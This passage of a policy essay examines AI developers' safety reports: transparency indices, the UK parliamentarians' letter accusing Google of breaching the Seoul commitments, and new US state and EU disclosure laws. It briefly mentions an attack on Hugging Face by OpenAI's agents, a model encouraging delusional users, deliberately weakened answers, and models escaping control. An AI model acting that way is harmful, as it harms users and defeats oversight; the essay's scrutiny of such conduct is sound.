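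Anthropic kept the restrictions and changed only whether users could see them. Still, the case is a good example of what a detailed report can achieve. Users would have struggled to detect the policy on their own, because a deliberately weakened answer looks much like an ordinary poor one. Once Anthropic described the policy in writing, people with a strong interest in the subject could object, and within about a day the company reversed its decision to hide the restrictions.

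Two things limit how far the example applies. First, the people affected were AI researchers, who read system cards, have large audiences online and in some cases compete with Anthropic. A hidden policy that harmed patients or schoolchildren might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Second, the episode gives companies a reason to disclose less. Anthropic drew intense criticism for a policy it had described openly, and a company that left the same policy out of its report might have drawn none.

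### Reasons for withholding information

Some details would help attackers if published, such as a jailbreak that still works or the exact questions on which a model gave useful advice about weapons. The White House and Seoul commitments both make exceptions for such details.

This is a good reason to withhold prompts and answers, but it rarely justifies withholding the conclusion. In the updated card, Google writes that Gemini 2.5 Pro has detailed biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge but can't consistently take a user through the "key bottleneck stages" of causing harm, without identifying those stages. Readers learn roughly how dangerous the model is from a statement that gives a would-be attacker almost no help.

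Developers also need to keep some questions secret so that the tests keep working. Google withholds its assurance test questions even from the team that builds the model, because that team might otherwise tune the model to pass. Published questions can also end up in a later model's training data. That model will look safer than it is if it has memorised the right responses to a list of harmful requests, or more dangerous if it has memorised the answers to a virology exam.

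Keeping the questions secret is therefore reasonable, but readers also need to know whether the model saw any of them in training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it scored adequately disclosed this overlap.

Trade secrets are a stronger reason for withholding training data and methods than for withholding safety results. A competitor could learn something valuable from the exact mix of data used to train Gemini, but much less from the number of hacking tasks the model solved, particularly when Google had already published a page of capability scores to show that it was ahead. Some cases in between are harder. For example, a full account of how a company got the best performance from a model in a dangerous-capability evaluation might help a rival improve its own products. But without some account, outsiders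 can't tell whether a model scored low because it lacked the capability or because the company put too little effort into the test.

Writing a report also takes staff time, which is especially hard for smaller developers to spare. As with GPT-4.1, this justifies a shorter report, but not one without results.

None of these reasons explains Google's first card well. Google published the missing results twelve days later, so it evidently did not consider them too dangerous or commercially sensitive to release. Lack of time is the most plausible excuse, but even one sentence stating that the model had reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks would have been more informative than the card.

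### Two indices of transparency

Several groups have tried to measure disclosure across the industry. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores each company on 100 indicators. Each indicator is a piece of information the company could disclose, and the company gets a point for disclosing it adequately. The indicators cover the data, labour and computing power used to build a model, the model itself, and how people use it after release.

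In the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues found an average score of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little to gain from a very good one. Meta lost 29 points, about half its previous score, and OpenAI lost 14.

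Part of the fall may come from changes in the index. The researchers rewrote many of the indicators for 2025 and added new companies, including xAI and two Chinese developers. Six companies, including Anthropic, did not submit their own reports, so the researchers had to gather the information themselves. Companies that did submit a report scored considerably higher. But some of the decline is real, because some companies stopped disclosing facts they had published before.

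A high score also does not mean that a company has published a good safety report. The first 27 indicators on Stanford CRFM's score sheet for Meta all concern data and computing, and the company earned seven of them. A developer could disclose everything on that list and still leave out its dangerous-capability results. The more relevant finding is that companies usually publish some risk evaluations but often describe the methods too briefly for outsiders to repeat them.

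The Future of Life Institute instead has outside experts grade companies for its AI Safety Index. For the Summer 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
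|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | D- |

None of the ten indicators in the "information sharing" grade covers whether a company published a safety report with its latest model. They include whether it discloses the standing instructions given to its chatbot, answered the institute's own survey, and endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The last measures agreement with a policy more than openness. The "risk assessment" grade, on which no company got more than a C+, is more relevant because it covers dangerous-capability evaluations, how well companies explain them, and testing by outsiders.

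Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. The institute credits it with a more detailed safety framework and with paying outsiders who find flaws related to catastrophic risks, but still recommends measurable thresholds and a way to audit the framework. This suggests some progress since the Llama 4 card, though a D+ for risk assessment leaves Meta well behind the top three. The improvement is consistent with Meta's fall in the Stanford index, because that index appeared seven months earlier and gives a lot of weight to training data.

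The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume that official documents are truthful. It also struggles to tell a company that does little safety work from one that does the work but doesn't disclose it. A low grade is therefore better evidence of poor disclosure than of a dangerous model.

NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reported that Mistral, the French company that came last, told AFP the index doesn't suit its way of developing models. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify, so its objection is reasonable for safeguards that work only when a company runs the model itself. It is weaker for dangerous-capability evaluations. Mistral can test a downloadable model before release as easily as Google can test Gemini, and it has more reason to publish the results, since it can't add protections to other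 people's copies later.

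## The UK parliamentarians' letter and whether Google broke its promise

On 29 August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians published an open letter to Sir Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, accusing the company of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. They called this a "troubling breach of trust", which went further than calling Google's reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro late or thin. Google replied that it was keeping the commitments. Who is right depends partly on whether a voluntary promise binds a company only to its exact words or also to what a reasonable reader would take them to mean.

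### The signatories and their three requests

PauseAI UK, the British branch of the campaign group PauseAI, organised the letter, and its volunteers emailed their MPs asking them to sign. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now has 63 signatories: 14 MPs, 22 members of the House of Lords, and 27 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The Lords include the former defence secretary Lord Browne of Ladyton, the digital rights campaigner Baroness Kidron, and the bishops of Oxford and Leeds. The signatories come from more than ten parties. But the 14 MPs are about 2% of the House of Commons, and members of the devolved legislatures can't pass a UK-wide AI law, so the letter is better evidence of broad concern than of enough votes to pass legislation.

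The parliamentarians asked Google DeepMind to:

- accept that a model is "deployed" once the public can use it;
- publish a timeline for the safety reports on all its future models;
- disclose, for each release, which government agencies and independent testers took part, and exactly when.

PauseAI had made the same requests at a protest outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June. Before the protest, PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* said that more than 100 people would attend. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* accepted that current models were not dangerous enough to cause mass destruction, but argued that companies allowed to ignore their promises while the risks were low would be even harder to hold to account later. PauseAI ultimately wants to halt frontier AI development until developers can make advanced systems safe. The letter does not demand this, so a politician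 could sign it without supporting a halt.

The argument about precedent is reasonable, but public accusations of this kind might also lead other companies to conclude that it is safer not to sign commitments, or to insist on vaguer wording. Google was open to this accusation only because it had signed the Seoul commitments.

### Why the letter went to Google

Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was concerned about other companies too and had focused on Google because it was nearby. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has its headquarters in London. xAI was not an obvious target when the campaign began, because the June protest took place nine days before Grok 4 launched. OpenAI had signed the Seoul commitments, but a letter about GPT-4.1 would first have had to show that the model was a frontier model.

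Zach Stein-Perlman, the AI Lab Watch blogger who had criticised xAI's safety framework, disliked the letter's focus on Google. In an online discussion of the letter, he ranked Google no lower than third for publishing test results and considered Meta and xAI far worse. One reply was that Meta and xAI already had bad reputations for safety, whereas few people knew about Google's lapse. Another was that Google's conduct mattered more because it was technically ahead of both. These are fair reasons for campaigners to choose Google, though people who read only the letter might not realise that some of Google's rivals disclosed less.

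### Paragraph I: testing before release

In its background document on the letter, PauseAI claimed only that Google had violated the "spirit" of paragraph I, in which companies promise to assess a model's risks before deploying it. It pointed out that Google published its first report almost a month after the release and that the report did not mention external testing. Neither point fits paragraph I very well, because it requires companies to assess risks, not to publish the results. Google says it tested the model before release. The late report doesn't prove a breach, though it may raise doubts about how thorough those tests were.

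Google disclosed more serious evidence only when the letter came out, telling TIME that it had not shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI until after the model's release on 25 March. The institute could still find problems for Google to fix, but its results came too late to affect the decision to release. Most of the benefit of government testing comes from doing it before the public can use the model.

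Even so, the wording of paragraph I does not clearly require earlier access. PauseAI UK's letter summarised it as a promise of safety tests "before deploying", with input from "independent third-party evaluators" as appropriate. Those phrases come from two sentences. The first commits companies to assess risks before deployment. Under the second, in AGORA's copy of the text, risk assessments "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate". The second sentence sets no date for the external evaluations, and "as appropriate" leaves the company a good deal of discretion.

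The British institute also had no special claim to test the model. Paragraph I mentions evaluations by a company's home government, but Google's home government is that of the United States, because Google signed the commitments, not its London laboratory. TIME's account of Google's answer does not mention any American agency, so it does not show whether the US government tested the model.

Google also named three private testers to TIME. In the discussion with Stein-Perlman, one critic inferred that if UK AISI had no access before release, these testers probably had none either. That is plausible but far from certain, since a company may find it easier to give early access to a contractor than to a government.

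Google's statement to TIME made it harder to tell when the safety checks took place. A spokesperson said that its models undergo safety checks by UK AISI and others "as part of our development process", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Many readers would take this to mean that the checks happened before release. The statement is accurate only if Google was still developing the model after hundreds of millions of people could use it, which Google implied by calling the March version "experimental".

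### Paragraph VIII: disclosing who took part

PauseAI's strongest charge was that Google "explicitly" violated paragraph VIII, which requires companies to explain "how, if at all", outsiders such as governments help assess their models' risks. The table combines PauseAI's timeline with TIME's report.

| Date in 2025 | What Google disclosed about outside testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|
| Early April | No answer when *Fortune* asked about UK AISI |
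| 16 April | Nothing in the first model card |
| 28 April | Outside testers had taken part, but no names |
| June | Still no names in the technical report |
| 29 August | UK AISI, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, in answer to TIME |

For just over five months after the release, the public did not know whether any government had tested the model. The parliamentarians wrote that Google "refused to confirm" this. More exactly, Google did not answer *Fortune*'s questions, but that still falls short of paragraph VIII, which calls for an explanation.

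Google has some possible defences. Paragraph VIII has no deadline, so Google may have kept its promise by answering in August. The paragraph refers to a company's "models and systems" in general, so one account of how Google works with outside testers might cover all its models. It also doesn't require companies to name the testers, and by May Google had disclosed that external testers examined weapons risks.

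These defences are weaker than those under paragraph I. Paragraph VIII lists governments as its first example of outsiders, and Google did not disclose in its reports whether any had taken part. The paragraph also has no exception for commercial secrets. Google could have complied by including one sentence on the first day, and it had several later chances to add one. It therefore probably broke the wording of paragraph VIII, at least until August.

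The British government's secrecy might explain some of Google's silence. In January 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan was asked in Parliament whether UK AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. He said the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it can test, because of commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If Google had agreed to similar secrecy in 2025, it would have had a better reason for not answering *Fortune*. But it never gave that reason, and it named the institute to TIME in August. Narayan's answer also shows that the signatories' third request needs the government's cooperation as well as Google's.

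### Paragraph VII and the promise to report

Paragraph VII requires "public transparency" about how a company carries out the earlier paragraphs, including its risk assessments. The parliamentarians quoted those two words but gave an incomplete account of what Google had published. They wrote that "only a minimal 'model card'" had appeared a month after the release. The card appeared after 22 days, and they didn't mention the detailed evaluations that followed on 28 April or the technical report in June. By the end of August, Google had disclosed a good deal about its own tests. The parliamentarians could fairly have complained that it did so late, but the paragraph has no deadline.

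TIME and Nolan pointed to a different clause, not quoted in the letter, in which companies affirm their commitment to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and limitations. Stein-Perlman objected that this clause does not require a company to report at the time of release, so Google had not necessarily broken it. He made the same point about the White House commitments. His reading of the wording is correct.

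One person replied that reporting is useful only if it comes in time, and that the natural time is the day people start using the model. A company shouldn't make a promise knowing that most people will take it to mean more, and later defend itself by citing the narrower meaning. Someone else referred Stein-Perlman to PauseAI's analysis of paragraphs I and VIII. Stein-Perlman then apologised for criticising the letter without having read everything, and agreed that, on balance, Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments. He added that perhaps he just didn't care much about these particular ones. This concession doesn't undermine his point about the missing deadline, since PauseAI had based its case mainly on other paragraphs.

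### What a reasonable reader would expect

Read literally, the Seoul commitments would let Google publish its first report on Gemini 2.5 Pro after withdrawing the model. Hardly anyone who heard governments announce "public transparency" would have accepted that, so some time limit is implied, though it isn't obvious that the limit was the day of release. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit, but didn't publish its system card until August. Anyone following the industry closely would have known that reports could come well after a launch. Google's delay was poor, but not extraordinary by industry standards.

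The implied promise about outside testing is stronger. The British government had co-hosted the summit and set up an institute, UK AISI, to test advanced models. Although the institute had no right to demand access, a reader would reasonably have expected to learn whether it had tested a model that Google called its most intelligent. Google's own defence supports this expectation. In August, it cited testing by UK AISI as evidence that it was fulfilling its commitments, which makes it hard to argue that the institute's role did not concern the public.

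Most readers would also assume that a company gets outside evaluations before a release, when the results can still change its plans. Google did not meet that expectation with UK AISI. It may have met it with the three private firms, but TIME does not say when they did their tests.

Google probably broke the wording of one paragraph, and it did less than a reasonable reader would expect on both timing and outside testing. The parliamentarians went too far in writing that Google would be "among the first to abandon" the commitments, because a company that had abandoned them would not have published detailed results four months before the letter. But when Google claimed to be fulfilling the commitments, it didn't mention that the institute received the model only after the public did. TIME reported this fact, the most damaging to Google's case, alongside the claim.

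### The senators' letter to OpenAI

A year earlier, five US senators had taken a different approach with OpenAI, sending its chief executive, Sam Altman, twelve questions and asking for answers by 13 August. Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King wrote the letter, dated 22 July 2024, in response to press reports about OpenAI's safety and employment practices (US Senate, 2024). The Decoder's *U.S. Senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions* mentions one report that the company had rushed GPT-4o through safety testing in a week.

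Several of the senators' questions were about staff, such as whether OpenAI would stop enforcing agreements that permanently barred employees from criticising it. Others resembled the later British requests. The senators asked whether independent experts could test OpenAI's systems before release, and whether US government agencies could test its next foundation model before deployment. They also asked for documents showing how the company planned to meet its White House commitments. They did not accuse OpenAI of breaking those commitments or ask for a safety report on GPT-4o.

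OpenAI replied before the deadline. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024), OpenAI assured the senators that it was dedicated to safety and that its employees could raise concerns. In a post on X on 1 August, reproduced by NDTV, Altman wrote that OpenAI was working with the US AI Safety Institute on an agreement to provide early access to its next foundation model. OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card on 8 August. The senators may have hastened its release, but neither their questions nor OpenAI's reply shows that they did.

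The American letter had some practical advantages. Specific questions with a deadline are harder to deflect than a general accusation, because an unanswered question is easy to spot. All five senators could also plausibly threaten OpenAI with new laws in its home country, whereas more than a third of the UK signatories sat in devolved legislatures without that power. But the senators obtained only assurances and a planned agreement, with no enforceable duty to publish anything.

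Google responded to the British letter mainly through statements to the press. PauseAI UK's page for the letter includes no reply from Hassabis to the signatories. Google may nevertheless have changed its practice on early access. The question in Parliament in January 2026 was based on the premise that Google DeepMind had let UK AISI test Gemini 3 before release. Narayan neither confirmed nor disputed this. If the premise is right, Google gave UK AISI early access that it had not given for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

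Hassabis has since supported stronger outside scrutiny. In July 2026, he called for a new American watchdog with the power to screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). A body with that power would not depend on a company's view of which outside evaluations are "appropriate".

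### Labour's promise and the delayed bill

The Labour Party had promised to replace such voluntary arrangements with law. In February 2024, while Labour was in opposition, its technology spokesman Peter Kyle proposed making AI companies share test data with government officials. Computing's *Labour party plans to force AI developers to share test data* reports that the plan would also have required companies to conduct safety tests with "independent oversight" and to tell officials when they planned to develop systems above a certain level of capability.

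Kyle put the promise more broadly that June. *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety* (Davies, 2024) quotes him as saying that Labour would "require the frontier AI labs to release their safety data" and put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing. If companies had to share their results only with officials, the public might still have known nothing about Gemini 2.5 Pro's tests for 22 days. A duty to "release" the data could mean publishing it, but Kyle did not specify.

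He also said the law would set the standards "already in the voluntary code". That would have made the promises enforceable but not necessarily clearer. A law that only copied the Seoul commitments would have no deadline for reports, and Google could have made the same arguments in court that its defenders made online.

Labour's election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* points out that neither the 2024 King's Speech, which set out the new Labour government's plans, nor its background notes explained what developers would have to do. According to TIME, news reports in February 2025 said that ministers had delayed the plans in order to align more closely with the Trump administration's hands-off approach. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro the following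 month, no British law required a safety report.

Kyle, by then technology secretary, received two parliamentary questions about Google that summer. The first, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), asked him to hold talks with the company about its compliance with the voluntary Seoul commitments. The second, also titled *Google* (2025), asked for his assessment of its compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, gave the same answer to both in early July. She said that the government expected signatories "to stand by their agreements", that UK AISI was in discussions with the major developers, and that ministers welcomed a recent Google framework on the risk of deception by AI models.

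Clark did not mention Gemini 2.5 Pro. The department that ran UK AISI was well placed to know whether and when the institute had tested the model, but the public learned this from Google seven weeks later. The government declined to judge a specific case, which left campaigners and journalists to enforce a promise that the government had helped to create.

On 8 July, Clark answered another question, this one about compulsory testing before deployment. She said the government "will bring forward AI legislation" to meet its manifesto commitment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A witness later told a parliamentary inquiry that a consultation on the bill was rumoured to have slipped into the new year. The witness also said the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", according to the transcript published by the UK Parliament.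 A bill with that scope might never have applied to the models in these disputes.

### Parliament's calls for a law in 2026

Pressure from Parliament grew during 2026. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in May an MP argued that relying on voluntary commitments was insufficient, and a minister replied that existing regulations already applied to AI at the point of use. Regulation at that stage does little for safety reports, because a developer decides what to test and publish before anyone uses the model. In a Lords debate on 4 June, Lord Holmes called for a bill to end the "wait-and-see, voluntary, partial, piecemeal approach" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord McNally, who had signed the letter to Google, spoke next.

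The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents prompted a more direct challenge from Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee. On 4 September, she wrote to Narayan, who had become minister for AI. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether the government still considered voluntary commitments sufficient and how confident it was in developers' tests before deployment. Like the US senators, she set a deadline for a reply, in her case 18 September.

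Ten days after her letter, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, called for an AI bill and a single regulator. The committee noted in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that developers work with UK AISI voluntarily and that the institute "has no statutory power". Regulators can neither test a model before release nor block it. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) write in *AI & Human Rights* that a new statutory body could do both under the committee's proposals. The three lawyers warn that one regulator for every industry might lack specialist knowledge of fields such as healthcare, but this warning applies more to how organisations use AI than to how developers test frontier models.

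At least three signatories of the letter to Google sat on the Joint Committee on Human Rights during its inquiry into AI. Baroness Kennedy of The Shaws attended a session in December 2025 (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025), and Baroness Chakrabarti and Sir Desmond Swayne attended another in February 2026 (transcript of the same title, 2026). This overlap shows some continuity between the letter and the inquiry, but not that the letter led to the inquiry. The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions made with AI, and late model cards were at most a small part of its work.

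Under its proposals, a regulator could have tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before the model's release on 25 March. The public would have benefited only indirectly, however, unless the law also required the developer or the regulator to publish the findings.

The government was due to respond by 14 November. That deadline passed "with no commitments", according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. Breese (2026) had reported in October, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go. Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats* reported that Narayan promised a few days later to "legislate wherever necessary", but he was speaking about defences against cyberattacks. He urged developers not to release systems whose risks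 they could not adequately control.

A second committee's report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, dealt more directly with the subject of the 2025 letter. In it, MPs identified ten gaps in Britain's approach, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain access to models, the lack of independent checks on developers' safety claims, and the need for safety evidence before release. Statutory access powers would give UK AISI the kind of early access it did not have to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

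On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough as AI develops, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). He called for an international agreement under which developers would be open about risks and independent experts could check how the companies managed them. For now, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluations, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, but they were free to decline both.

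## What the new laws require, tested on the three disputed releases

While British ministers delayed their bill, three American states enacted laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety reports. California acted in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. The European Union also has rules for such models, but they require developers to give most safety findings to a regulator instead of the public. None of these rules applied when Google, OpenAI and xAI released Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. If the state laws had applied, xAI would very probably have broken them. Google and OpenAI might have too, depending on a figure that neither company has disclosed.

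### California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, partly by keeping the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost whether or not their uses were risky. He then convened a group of experts to propose a policy. According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to carry out the group's recommendations and took a "very light-touch approach". Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also calls SB 1047 the stricter of the two.

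Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a "transparency report" before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The White House, Hiroshima and Seoul texts set no such deadline.

Every frontier developer has to include some basic facts in the report, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. A large frontier developer, meaning one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also summarise:

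- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- any other steps it took to follow its own safety framework.

A model card or system card with this information meets the requirement. The developer may redact details to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But it must describe and justify the redactions, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Under the Seoul commitments, a company could withhold information without telling anyone that it had.

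SB 53 covers a much narrower range of risks than the voluntary promises. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Grok's antisemitic comments and GPT-4.1's encouragement of delusional users both fall outside this definition. A developer could comply fully without mentioning either kind of behaviour, whereas the 2023 White House commitments called for a discussion of fairness and bias.

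Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. If they don't, or if they fail to publish a report or make a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, California can fine them up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish the basic facts, but the law sets no fine if it doesn't. The maximum fine is also small for the companies it covers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, or roughly $1 million every minute and a half.

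SB 53 also covers models that are never released. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If OpenAI's staff were using GPT-6.1 Astra when the company cancelled its release, state officials should eventually learn about any such assessment, but the public has no right to see it.

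### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California's bill became law. The governor signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes with lawmakers and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The changes brought the law close to California's by replacing much of the original wording with California's text, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

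The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a transparency report with the same contents and deadline as California's. Most of the differences between the two laws are in other provisions. In New York, a large developer must describe its framework "in detail", register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and renew its registration every two years. The office will publish a list of registered companies. It can also make rules and may consider adding to what companies must publish, so New York could later require fuller reports without another law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

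Illinois went further. Its bill, SB 315, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the transparency report requirement almost word for word, but requires large developers to supply their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. From 2028, they must also hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow the law's rules on frameworks and reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this.

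The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act, and must describe any material failure to comply. Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. With nearly every safety report discussed so far, outsiders have to trust the developer's account of its own tests, and the audit could address that weakness. But it covers only compliance, so an auditor could confirm that a company followed its framework without judging whether the framework was good or the model was safe.

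SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027 but does not require large developers to have a framework until 2028. It sets no separate date for the duty to publish transparency reports, so that duty presumably begins in 2027. Companies would then spend a year having to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This should matter little, because California already requires one.

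### The European rules

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Its stricter duties cover models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. They must publish a summary of the training data, but they need not publish the results of their safety tests.

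The details are in a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the act. Signatories agree to give the AI Office a "model report" on their risk assessment and safeguards by the time they place a model on the European market. They need to publish only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

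A regulator can therefore check the developer's work, as it can with cars and planes. The arrangement does little to help other readers of a safety report, such as a business choosing a model or a researcher who doubts the company's conclusions.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
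| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Report due | By deployment | By deployment | By deployment | By placing on the market |
| Main reader | The public | The public | The public | The AI Office |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

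EU law sets by far the largest penalties but imposes the weakest duty to inform the public. For Alphabet, a fine of 3% of turnover would be more than $10 billion.

### How the laws define "frontier" and "deploy"

The three states all define a frontier model as one trained on broad data for a wide range of tasks, using more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes.

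If GPT-4.1 exceeded the fixed threshold, OpenAI's argument that o3 was stronger would not exempt it. But the threshold also excludes some models that critics cared about. Meta's Llama 4 Scout was probably well below it, so Meta could have released the model in any of the three states without a report. Scout is probably below the EU's threshold too.

The states define deployment almost identically too. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition applies regardless of whether users pay, how many there are, or whether the company calls the model finished. It therefore covers the first release of Deep Research, to $200-a-month subscribers, and the release of Google's cybersecurity model to selected organisations. This is stricter than the definition the UK parliamentarians wanted,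 under which deployment began with public access.

The definition excludes access given for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model", and Illinois also excludes access given primarily for research. External testing can therefore go ahead before the report comes out. EU law instead uses "placing on the market", which means first supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not customers pay.

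### Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 under the new laws

All three developers would count as large. xAI's own revenue in 2024 may have been below $500 million, but the laws include affiliates' revenue, and Musk also controlled the social network X, whose revenue was well above that. All three released their models without a safety report. Their training compute remains uncertain because none of them disclosed it.

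Grok 4 is the easiest to judge. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip at the time, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and developers might achieve 40% of that in training. At that rate, 100,000 chips would need about 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. xAI said it had used a cluster of 200,000 chips for Grok 4, so the model very probably exceeded the threshold. If so, xAI would have broken the state laws on 9 July 2025, six weeks before the date on its model card.

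xAI's silent removal of UK AISI's name and a passage on weapons risk from that card might have caused a further problem. A developer that redacts information from a report required by SB 53 has to say so and give a reason. The law does not require testers' names, so xAI could argue that it had only deleted something optional. That argument would be harder to make about the passage on weapons, which concerned the results of a risk assessment.

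Google could have argued that it had not deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro at all, if the primary purpose of the experimental release was to collect feedback and improve the model. The argument would probably have failed, because Google had opened the model to the general public for their own use. But a company could still dispute what counts as a "primary" purpose, and the argument would be stronger for a smaller developer preview.

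If Google did deploy the model on 25 March and it exceeded the threshold, the report was late. The card of 16 April would not have brought Google into compliance, because it contained no results on catastrophic risks and did not mention outside evaluators. The detailed evaluations of 28 April probably would have, because they disclosed that outside testers had taken part, and the states require the "extent" of their involvement, not their names or the dates of their tests. Google could thus have obeyed all three state laws from then on without revealing that UK AISI had received the model only after the public did. The parliamentarians requested that information, but none of the three laws requires it.

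Whether the laws would cover GPT-4.1 depends almost entirely on compute. Its API release on 14 April clearly counts as deployment, because developers use an API to combine a model with their own software. It is not publicly known whether its training took 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI promoted it as a cheaper replacement for GPT-4.5, which suggests a smaller model, but a small model can still need a lot of training. GPT-4.1 mini and nano are less likely to qualify.

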